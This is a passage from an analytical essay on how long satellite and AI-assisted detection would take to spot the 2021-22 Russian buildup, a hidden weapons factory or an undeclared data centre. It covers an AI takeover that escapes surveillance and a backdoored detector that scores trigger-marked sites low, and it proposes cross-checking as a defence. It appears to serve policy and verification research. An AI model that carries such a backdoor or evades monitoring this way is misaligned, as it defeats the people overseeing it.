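The institute was also right that an attack was not imminent, since the invasion was 115 days away. But a reader who took "not imminent" to mean "not planned" would have been wrong.

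Commercial radar contributed near the end of the buildup, when an image from 23 February showed a Russian armoured unit in the area between Belgorod and the border. Early on 24 February, Jeffrey Lewis's team in California, which had helped to identify China's missile silos, noticed a traffic jam on Google Maps on a road in the same area. The team probably recognised the start of the invasion before it was announced, but this gave only a few hours of warning.

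### Counting them

The number of troops was harder to establish than their presence. OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022) gives 90,000 near the border in early November. The American map, ODNI's *Potential for 175,000 Russian Forces Near Ukraine* (2021), gives about 70,000 a month later. Russia had not obviously withdrawn troops in between, so the two figures probably cover different areas or different kinds of troops.

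The map shows about 50 battalion tactical groups, which are self-contained units of infantry, tanks and artillery. A total of 70,000 people works out at 1,400 per group. WHDH, a Boston television station, describes a group as about 1,000 troops plus supporting elements, so the same 50 groups could mean 50,000 front-line soldiers or 70,000 people in all. An analyst who counts every tank correctly still has to choose how many people to assume per group, and that choice can change the total by 40%.

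Multipliers also fail when soldiers are not with their equipment. The tanks at Yelnya in November suggested several thousand troops, but most of the soldiers may not have arrived until January. Sending the equipment first helped Russia, because moving heavy equipment 3,000 km from Siberia by rail takes weeks, while the crews can follow in days. According to the map, Russia planned to move groups to and from the border to obscure its intentions, and equipment left at training ranges could allow "a rapid, final buildup".

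The headline figure of 175,000 was a forecast for up to 100 groups. Satellites cannot photograph soldiers who have not arrived, so the forecast must have relied on knowledge of Russia's plans. The forecast was close. In February, Estonia's foreign intelligence service estimated more than 150,000 troops, according to War on the Rocks' *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine* (2022). The Moscow Times (2022) reported that British officials at the time thought 14 more battalions were on their way, which would add 14,000 to 25,000 people at the rates above. The New York Review of Books puts the final total at 190,000, about 9% more than the forecast, though the two figures may not cover the same forces.

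### Judging what they were for

A large force near a border can be preparing an invasion, making a threat or training. In the spring, an exercise explained the troops' presence. CSIS's *Moscow’s Continuing Ukrainian Buildup* notes that the autumn buildup had no such explanation. The Zapad exercise had ended, and its units should have gone home. War on the Rocks reports that British officials became more worried when important units stayed in Belarus with large stocks of ammunition. Supplies were another useful sign, because an army that only wants to frighten its neighbour has much less need for medical stores and food for a long campaign.

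These signs made an invasion seem more likely but could also have been part of an expensive bluff. The American judgement in October drew on intercepted communications and human sources as well as satellite images, according to a Washington Post investigation reposted by Energy Bulletin. The investigation says American agencies had penetrated Russia's political leadership, spy services and armed forces at several levels. At the October briefing, the advisers could describe the routes to Kyiv, a plan to remove President Volodymyr Zelensky, and unusual increases in Russian funding for military reserves.

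*The secret planning that kept the White House a step ahead*, a Washington Post column, quotes a remark that this detail, more than the buildup itself, was "really the eye opener". The column adds that Russia's main hope was a quick strike on Kyiv by a fairly small group of elite troops. An analyst who judged the plan only by the number of tanks could have missed that.

Knowing the plan did not tell U.S. officials whether Putin would carry it out. In October the advisers told Biden that they expected an attack but could not say when. For months afterwards, the administration maintained in public that Putin had not made a final decision. On 18 February, Biden said for the first time that he was convinced Putin had made it, as Michigan Public (2022) reported. If Putin did decide late, better satellites and faster analysis could not have revealed the decision in October.

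### Why Paris, Berlin and Kyiv were not convinced

Biden shared some of the intelligence with the British, French, German and Italian leaders at a summit in Rome on 30 and 31 October. Only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible. When Haines briefed NATO's ambassadors in mid-November, Britain, Canada and the Baltic states accepted her data, but French and German officials argued that Russia would struggle to occupy Ukraine with the forces it had assembled.

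That argument was sound but incomplete. Many experts, including some in Ukraine, shared the view that more than 100,000 troops were too few to take cities such as Kyiv and Kharkiv without massive losses, according to The Moscow Times (2025). The mistake was to assume that Putin had made the same calculation. The Russian plan, which the Americans had obtained, allowed only three to four days to seize Kyiv. Because Putin expected an invasion to succeed, evidence that it would fail was only a weak reason to think he wouldn't order one.

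France also had diplomatic reasons for doubt. *Blinded By Bias* (2025), by the Dutch research centre HCSS, cites France's long relationship with Russia, its commitment to continuing negotiations over eastern Ukraine and a belief that a large war would be irrational. French and German officials remembered America's false claims about Iraq's weapons, according to a passage quoted in *The Road to War* (2022) from Lawyers, Guns & Money. Some officials also recalled that, only months before, Washington had badly overestimated how long Afghanistan's government would last.

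A calculation with invented numbers shows how much such memories can matter. Suppose a buildup like this is three times as likely before an invasion as before a bluff. Officials in one capital start with odds of 1 to 4 on an invasion, and the images raise these to 3 to 4. Officials in another start at 1 to 20 and reach 3 to 20. Both groups then hear that the Americans have obtained a war plan. The first group trusts the report and multiplies its odds by 20, which gives 15 to 1, or 94%. The second remembers Iraq and multiplies by only 2, which gives 3 to 10, or 23%. If the second group had trusted the report as much as the first, it would have reached 75% despite its lower starting odds.

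The allies asked for more proof and got some. But American agencies rarely share raw intelligence, because a leak could reveal their sources, so the evidence most likely to convince the French and Germans was the hardest to show them. Commercial images could be shared without that risk, but they could only confirm that the troops existed, which was not in dispute. An unnamed German official told the Financial Times that Berlin agreed with the American and British assessment of the forces but interpreted it differently.

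It's unclear how long German intelligence remained sceptical. Germany's foreign intelligence chief, Bruno Kahl, later said that his service had been confident of a large-scale invasion two weeks before it began. The Ukrainian news site Hvylya reports that Berlin ruled out an attack on Kyiv until the missiles landed. Kahl was in Kyiv for meetings when the invasion began and had to leave by road, which suggests he didn't expect an imminent attack on the city.

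Ukraine's government was divided. On 20 November General Kyrylo Budanov, the head of military intelligence, said publicly that Russia was preparing to attack in January or February, and that his estimate nearly matched the Americans'. Zelensky had heard the warning privately from the US secretary of state on 2 November but found it too vague. When his foreign minister later pressed American officials for details, they offered none. Zelensky also feared that a public alarm would cause an economic panic, and he thought the Americans would have sent better weapons if they believed the danger was urgent.

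His position shows why a government can accept that an attack is possible and still not act as if it is coming. A false alarm would have slightly damaged Washington's credibility, but it could have caused capital flight and empty shops in Ukraine. A leader facing those risks would reasonably want stronger evidence before mobilising.

After about a month of briefings, the allies agreed that each government could keep its own view of the intelligence as long as they all began planning in case the Americans were right. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described this as a bargain in which Washington would take diplomacy seriously if the others took the planning seriously, according to LRT's *‘Only Brits and Balts were onboard’* (2022). NATO could therefore use some of the warning time without agreeing on Russia's purpose, whereas waiting for certainty would have left none of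 it.

### What Washington got wrong

The Americans identified Russia's plan correctly but overestimated how well it would work. Milley and his colleagues expected the Ukrainians to fight hard, but they thought Russia's advantage in troops and weapons meant Kyiv would fall. In the mid-October briefing, advisers estimated this would take a few days. Kyiv held, and Russia withdrew from around the city within about six weeks of invading.

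The evidence that worked well for detecting the invasion was much less useful for predicting its result. Images showed the number of tanks but not whether the crews had been told what they were about to do. The stolen plans contained Russia's expectations, including the mistaken ones. An agency that has correctly judged an opponent's intentions may also be tempted to trust the opponent's estimate of its own abilities.

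### What AI did, and what it could do now

There is no good public evidence that AI sped up the American judgement. Jones and the Post attribute the October briefing to satellite images, intercepts and human sources, and neither gives AI a role. American agencies may well have used Maven or other software to count vehicles or sort intercepts, but Maven's best-documented work on Ukraine began after the invasion.

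Today's tools would help most with noticing the equipment. Yelnya was a known base, so software could have checked every new image of it. Suppose a satellite photographs the base daily, one day in four is clear, and the software needs two clear images to recognise a large new vehicle park. By the earlier formula, the first clear image takes an average of 3.5 days. The second takes another four, so the software would flag the vehicle park after 7.5 days on average. If vehicles began arriving in late September, the public could have learned of them about four weeks sooner than it did. If they arrived in late October, as the Institute for the Study of War's account implies, the software would have saved almost no time.

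The other estimates in this table are rougher.

| Delay | In 2021 and 2022 | Likely saving with today's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing an image of a known base | same day | hours |
| Noticing new equipment at Yelnya | about one to five weeks | from almost nothing to four weeks |
| Matching train videos to units | unknown, perhaps days | most of the analysts' time |
| Judging the plan, in Washington | about 18 days | a few days at most |
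| Agreeing on the purpose, among allies | not complete before the invasion | probably none |

Suppose 500 video clips a week might show military trains, and each takes 15 minutes to check. Checking them all would take 125 hours, or about three analysts working full time. Software that picked out the 50 most useful clips would cut that to about 12 hours. This would speed up detection only if the analysts were falling behind, and it would not shorten the wait for a clip posted a week after the train passed.

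Software would have saved little time in Washington because analysts there already had good sources and knew the opponent well. Even if it had cut the 18 days to eight, the warning time would have risen only from 132 days to 142. Persuading the allies took much longer, and a faster American report would not have removed the doubts they had because of Iraq. A conclusion from a model they couldn't inspect might have made those doubts worse.

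### Why a hidden factory would be harder

Armies are easier to recognise than secret factories. Analysts had decades of pictures of Russian tanks, artillery and field hospitals, and they knew where many of the units were normally based. A Siberian army near Yelnya was suspicious partly because it was 3,000 km from its base. A new factory has no usual location to check against, and the defenders may never have seen another one like it.

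Movement also kept producing evidence that new images could capture, such as troops occupying the tents in January and a field hospital appearing in February. At the invented site, roofs hid most such changes from day 150 onward. Russia could not hide 190,000 soldiers under roofs, and having to send orders and supplies to so many people gave foreign agencies many chances to intercept a message or recruit a source. A fast builder with few human workers would give them far fewer chances.

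The army was harder to predict than a factory in one respect, because a leader can wait until a force has assembled before deciding whether to attack. The force can then attack within days or go home, as most of Russia's did in the spring. A factory's owner has to decide what to build before laying the foundations, and the machines then take months to install. Defenders who identify the factory early can therefore be more confident of how much time they have left.

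The 18 days Washington needed are a poor guide to how long the invented site would take to detect, because American analysts had been watching the same forces since April and had sources inside the Russian government. The defenders in the example start with 20,001 construction sites and no informant, and even in their quickest case they need 55 days to judge what the factory is for.

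## Comparing detection time with a fast builder's time

In the quickest case, the defenders reach a judgment about the hypothetical site's purpose on day 55. Whether that is early enough depends on how fast the builder works and how much AI can shorten detection.

### Adding up the delays

The table gives each delay in days, for the dry season and for a plant whose foundations match a known design. In the manual column, ordinary change-detection software still raises the cue on day 30, but people do all the work after that, with a backlog of images and three offices that answer requests one after another. In the current AI column, the defenders have cleared the backlog and joined their databases. Near-perfect AI recognises construction in the first usable image and needs no time for analysis, but it relies on the same satellites.

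| Step | Manual | Current AI | Near-perfect AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming visible | 1 | 1 | 1 | assumed |
| First coarse image | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | revisit time sourced, cloud assumed |
| Delivery | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | assumed |
| Flagging | 21 | 21 | 0 | assumed |
| Sharp image | 2 | 2 | 2 | assumed |
| First look | 31 | 1 | 0 | assumed |
| Joining sources | 30 | 12 | 34 | assumed |
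| Judging purpose | 10 | 10 | 8 | assumed |
| Reporting | 5 | 4 | 1 | saving on writing sourced, the rest assumed |
| **Total** | **108** | **59** | **54** | |

Near-perfect AI waits longest for other evidence because it reaches that step first. It has a sharp image on day 11, when the builder has cleared about half the land and laid no foundations. The power line doesn't appear in an image until day 45. If the foundations also form a recognisable layout only at about that time, even a perfect analyst couldn't recognise the site any earlier.

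More frequent low-resolution images would not help here either. Epoch AI says they are available roughly every three days, while high-resolution images are sporadic. A three-day revisit time would move the cue from day 30 to day 19, but both AI totals would stay the same because the defenders would still be waiting for the foundations.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a job is of limited use if the other parts stay slow. In its usual form, his law is

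speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and s is how many times faster it becomes.

In the manual column, people and their computers account for about 69 of the 108 days, so p is 64%. Making them ten times faster would cut detection time to 46 days, a speedup of 2.4 times. If they were infinitely fast, detection would still take 39 days, a speedup of 2.8 times.

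In practice, the defenders can't reach 39 days, because the layout is not recognisable until day 45 and the next sharp image arrives eight days later on average. This wait was not apparent when the office work was slow.

Of the 59 days needed with current AI, faster analysis could save at most the two days spent comparing designs and the four spent reporting. That makes p about 10%, so infinitely fast analysis would improve the total by a factor of only 1.1. If a person still takes a day to clear the report, the total is 54 days, as shown in the last column.

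Photographing the site more often would save the defenders more time than better AI would. The eight-day wait assumes that they get one in four daily satellite passes and that half of the passes are clear. If they reserved every daily pass for this site, they would get a sharp image every two days on average. That would save six days, compared with five for replacing current AI with near-perfect AI. They could do this for a few suspicious sites but not for 20,001.

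### How fast builders have worked

The best-documented fast projects are the AI data centres that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. Musk said the first, Colossus, took 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024). Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start to 24 April 2024, when a new road appeared on the site, and puts 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in operation on 2 September, 131 days later.

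The company worked so quickly because it put the computers in a closed Electrolux factory. According to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, other companies' large clusters took around 15 months. A builder who reuses a factory also avoids clearing a field, so software that looks for bare soil might never flag the site. The defenders would have to notice a new road, electrical equipment or cooling machinery instead.

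Crews cleared land for Colossus 2, but they also used an existing building. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the clearing to 28 February 2025 and the first working cluster to 19 October, 233 days later. According to Epoch AI, the company had projected that the site would reach a gigawatt of total power in 12 months, but after 13 months it had only about 490 MW of computing equipment.

Companies' own dates can be too optimistic. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* repeats the company's claim that it doubled the first Colossus in about 92 days, but Epoch's dates give 168. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, that its developer promised within 15 months of October 2024. The developer later postponed completion of the first phase to December 2026. The same report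 gives 18 to 30 months as the usual time from concept to operation.

Build times of 300 and 150 days are therefore plausible, although the only precedent for 150 days is in an existing building. No documented project of this size comes close to 60 days, so that figure assumes what a superhuman planner with many robots might achieve. Epoch normally allows 150 days just to fit out a data centre after the roof is complete, the same time as at the invented site, whereas the 60-day builder would have to do it in 30 days.

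Faster thinking can shorten design, ordering and coordination, and help a builder find ways around slow steps. At Colossus 2, the company put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, and Epoch thinks it may have done so to get faster approval. At the first Colossus, it started with air-cooled chillers and later replaced them with large cooling towers. A good planner might make many such choices.

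Even a fast builder can't make a ship cross the Pacific in a day, or get 40 transformers next week from a factory that produces ten a month. Concrete also needs time to harden. Engineers usually specify its strength at 28 days, although faster mixes exist and crews can often build on it sooner.

Suppose crews at the invented site spend 100 of the 300 days waiting for drawings, decisions or late parts. Perfect planning would cut the build time to 200 days. The builder would need more crews or an existing building to reach 150 days, and would probably need prefabricated halls and a stockpile of finished machines to reach 60. Buying these halls and machines before day 0 would leave records that could warn the defenders.

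### The warning time left

The simplest comparison subtracts each total from each build time, and a negative result means the report is too late.

| Build time | Manual | Current AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 days | 192 | 241 | 246 |
| 150 days | 42 | 91 | 96 |
| 60 days | −48 | 1 | 6 |

On these figures, current AI gives the defenders months against the first two builders and almost no time against the third. But the subtraction assumes that detection time is fixed, when a faster builder also reveals evidence sooner. If every stage of construction shortens in proportion, the 150-day builder's layout is recognisable on about day 22 and the roofs are on by day 75. For the 60-day builder, those dates are day 9 and day 30.

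| Build time, with a compressed calendar | Manual | Current AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 days | about 51 | about 112 | about 118 |
| 60 days | none | none | about 49 |

The defenders do better against the 150-day builder than expected from the subtraction. With current AI, their first sharp image arrives on day 31 and already shows the finished layout, so they don't have to wait for another.

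Against the 60-day builder, the first sharp image also arrives on about day 31, a day after the roofs are in place. The defenders see a large finished shell and can no longer compare its foundations with known designs. With near-perfect AI, they get their sharp image on day 10, a day after the layout becomes recognisable, and the report goes out on day 11.

Near-perfect AI therefore adds only five days of warning against the slow builder but 49 against the fastest one. More frequent images also add more warning against a fast builder. With Epoch's three-day revisit time, current AI would get its sharp image of the 60-day site on day 20, ten days before the roofs are complete, and leave 33 days of warning.

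These figures are averages, and waits for clear weather vary a lot. Current AI could detect the 60-day site in time if the sky clears early, and two weeks of cloud could cause even near-perfect AI to miss it.

### A rapid takeover

Defenders have the least time in Bostrom's fast takeoff, in which an AI could go from human ability to far beyond it in "minutes, hours, or days" (quoted in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, 2025). In the table, even the first coarse image takes nine days to arrive, so no improvement in image analysis could give warning of a takeoff that lasts two days.

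However, a takeoff of this kind would happen in software on computers that already exist. If the AI then needed a chemical plant or a drone factory, building it would start a new day 0, and the defenders would again have weeks or months. An AI that took off as fast as Bostrom describes would therefore evade satellite surveillance only if it could win without building much, or could build things too small to see. In *Superintelligence*, he imagined microscopic factories all over the world producing weapons at a set time, and a satellite that needs a hectare of cleared ground to detect construction would miss them.

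### An industrial explosion

Others expect AI to cause very fast growth in physical production, which would leave far more to see. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate that physical output in a fully automated economy would double roughly every year. The research group Forethought expects growth to speed up as robots get better at building more robots.

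While the defenders wait for their report, the builder's output grows by a factor of

2^(detection time / doubling time)

If output doubles every year, it grows by 12% during the 59 days that analysis takes with current AI, and by 23% during the 108 days that manual analysis takes. The defenders could probably cope with either. If output doubled every 60 days, it would nearly double before a report produced with current AI arrived, and would reach about three and a half times its starting level before a manual report did.

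A boom would be obvious to everyone, but it could also make an individual weapons plant harder to find by adding ordinary construction sites. In the earlier cueing example, 40 cues a day pointed to real construction, and the defenders accepted 50 cues in total. If the number of real cues doubled to 80 and the defenders still accepted only 50, they could accept at most 63% of the real ones, down from 75%.

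### Deterrence that depends on seeing

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close. This approach, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, works only if each side can see what the other is doing.

The table supports them fairly well for the buildings. If a rival built something like Colossus 2 and the defenders recognised its purpose as quickly as in the table, their report would come 174 days before the first cluster started working. The defenders might have longer, because the owner would still have to train a dangerous model on it.

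Critics doubt that buildings are the right thing to watch. AI Frontiers argues that new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data could matter as much as chips and data centres. It cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised US policymakers in January 2025 and needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals. West Point's Modern War Institute uses the same example, along with the Soviet Sputnik satellite of 1957, to argue that states can misjudge how advanced a rival is. The delays in the table do not apply to software improvements, because there is no construction to detect.

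AI Frontiers also warns that progress may be too fast to observe, that research may be spread over many sites, and that spying may cause a conflict. Either of two mistakes could be very harmful. A state might see a rival stockpiling chips and sabotage what was really a national cloud-computing project, or it might miss an important breakthrough.

The invented site shows how easily the first mistake could happen. At odds of 1 to 20, a government that attacked every equally suspicious site would hit about 20 harmless sites for each dangerous one. Faster detection would only let it attack sooner. For the threat to be safe as well as credible, the defenders need better evidence of what a site is for.

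*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, still assumes that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. That may well be right, but a state that feels it has to act and can't see clearly what its rival is doing may attack too early, which is the danger AI Frontiers describes.

A model of nuclear proliferation described by Harvard's Belfer Center assumes that AI steadily improves the technologies that help states build weapons secretly, while detection methods improve in steps. In that model, "detection may no longer suffice" without wider controls on those technologies. Satellites fit this pattern because a fast builder could improve its methods every week, while the defenders' revisit time falls only when somebody launches more satellites.

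### Hidden data centres under a treaty

An AI treaty could require states to declare their large data centres, and inspectors would have to look for undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how small an undeclared site must be to escape detection. They measure size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

Their main result is that sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which use roughly 10 MW, are mostly detectable if nobody disguises them. Such a site needs large cooling equipment, which is unusual on a building of only 2,000 m². At a tenth of that size, the chillers look like those on a hospital or a supermarket, and at a hundredth, the computers fit into a 12-metre container.

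The 10,000 figure rests on one study of an image classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. They also conclude that nobody can rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The upper end of that range equals the size of the first Colossus cluster.

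The study addresses whether a site can be found but not how long that takes. The methods of its fictional defenders suggest that it could take a long time. A 2,000 m² building covers only 20 ten-metre pixels, but their software needs about 100 changed pixels to detect anything. The defenders would instead have to look for cooling equipment in high-resolution images, and one sweep of the country would take about 40 days in the dry season. The Federation of American Scientists likewise found that publicly available satellite images were good for following construction but poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. At Ajman, an image taken 165 days before the developer announced the project shows work on the site.

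Identifying a building as a data centre doesn't establish what it is used for. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), satellite images are unlikely to distinguish data centres used for AI from others. 404 Media quotes Epoch's warning that even a perfect analysis may not reveal who is using the computers.

The best time to look depends on where the builder puts the site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that satellites and checks on suppliers could probably track the construction of underwater data centres, but that finding a completed one would be much harder. If analysts start looking for an underwater site even a week after it is completed, they might therefore never find it. A builder can disguise the digging for an underground site as mining, but the site may be easier to find once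 it is running.

Some researchers are more optimistic because a treaty would let inspectors trace chips as well as buildings. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposed US–Chinese agreement and reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock of advanced AI chips at 20.2 million, so the remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog quotes the group's view that a secret project would have less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough. The estimate is for a scenario in which the treaty partners keep far more computing power than the cheat.

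Inspections could save much more time than better image analysis. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining satellite images with inspections of suspect sites. Suppose the invented defenders know by day 45 that the site has all three warning signs and no identifiable owner. About eight ordinary sites in the country would also match that description. If a treaty let the defenders inspect all nine sites on 14 days' notice, the report could go out on day 63. If they had to wait for evidence from inside the building, it would go out on about day 289.

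The host country may refuse inspections, however. War on the Rocks points out that compliance checks can also reveal valuable secrets, and that better AI lets inspectors learn more from what they see. Improved detection could therefore make states less willing to admit inspectors.

### When the defenders' AI is weaker, late or compromised

The current AI column assumes that the defenders' software is available and honest. A fast builder might have a much better model than they do. The table allows a rough test of the effect, assuming that the defenders' weaker model needs five usable images to flag construction instead of three. The cue then comes on day 50 instead of day 30. Against the 300-day builder they lose no time, because the foundations weren't recognisable before day 45 anyway and the sharp image on day 52 shows them. Against the 150-day builder they lose 20 days and still have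 about 92 left.

A weaker model would be a bigger problem if the builder were trying to deceive it, because the builder could test its disguises on a model at least as good.

Procurement and security accreditation can leave defenders without a model that others already use. If approval for a classified network took a year, both of the faster builders could start and finish while the software was awaiting approval. Defenders with an older version would lose little time against a slow builder. Those with no AI after the cue would have the detection times in the manual column, and would lose 49 days against the 300-day builder and about 61 against the 150-day one.

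The most serious possibility is that the builder has compromised the defenders' software. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examined the security of American AI data centres and treated the hardware and software supply chains as ways in for a rival. According to Lawfare, data centre landlords rarely disclose their other tenants, so defenders who rent computing power may not know who shares the building. If the builder is an AI, the defenders might even be using a copy of it to read their images.

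A compromised detector could work normally on every test image and give a low score only to sites with a certain mark, such as three storage tanks in an unusual arrangement. The defenders would see excellent accuracy figures and get no cue to examine those sites. An intruder could also leave the scores alone and read the list of image requests. The builder would then know that the defenders had become suspicious and when the next satellite would pass.

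Random checks would eventually expose a false score, but in the earlier cueing example they reached a rejected site on about day 170. By then, the roofs are on in the 300-day case and both faster plants have started operating. A better defence is to run a simple detector from another supplier on the same images and investigate the sites where the results differ. If each detector had an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that both were would be one in 400. The chance would be higher if they shared a cloud provider or used chips with the same hidden flaw.

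If the defenders suspect a compromise, they can switch the AI off and return to manual analysis. They would still have 192 days of warning against the 300-day builder, but none against the 60-day builder.

### The assumption that changes the answer most

The next table starts from current AI in the dry season and changes one assumption at a time. The 60-day figures use the compressed calendar.

| Assumption changed | Warning, 300-day build | Warning, 60-day build |
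|---|---|---|
| None | 241 days | none |
| Near-perfect AI | 246 days | 49 days |
| Coarse images every three days | 241 days | 33 days |
| Weaker model that needs five images | 241 days | none |
| No AI after the cue | 192 days | none |
| Purpose shown by a distinctive part, not the layout | 161 days | 17 days |
| Purpose shown only by evidence from inside | 11 days | none |
| As above, but with inspections on 14 days' notice | 237 days | 10 days |

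For the 300-day builder, the source of the evidence about purpose matters most. If the foundations don't match a known design and only evidence from inside can show the purpose, the defenders lose 230 of their 241 days. No change to the AI in the table has nearly as large an effect. In that case, even near-perfect AI would leave them only 14 days, because the evidence wouldn't be available until day 285.

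Detecting the 60-day builder in time depends most on getting a sharp image before the roofs are complete. Better software and more frequent images both make that more likely. A distinctive part that stands outdoors also helps, because the defenders can still photograph it after day 30.

Weather can matter as much as either. In the rainy season, defenders with only cameras would get no cue until even the slow builder had finished the roofs. With radar, they would get the cue on about day 17, but for the closer look they would still need a clear sky or radar sharp enough to show the foundations.
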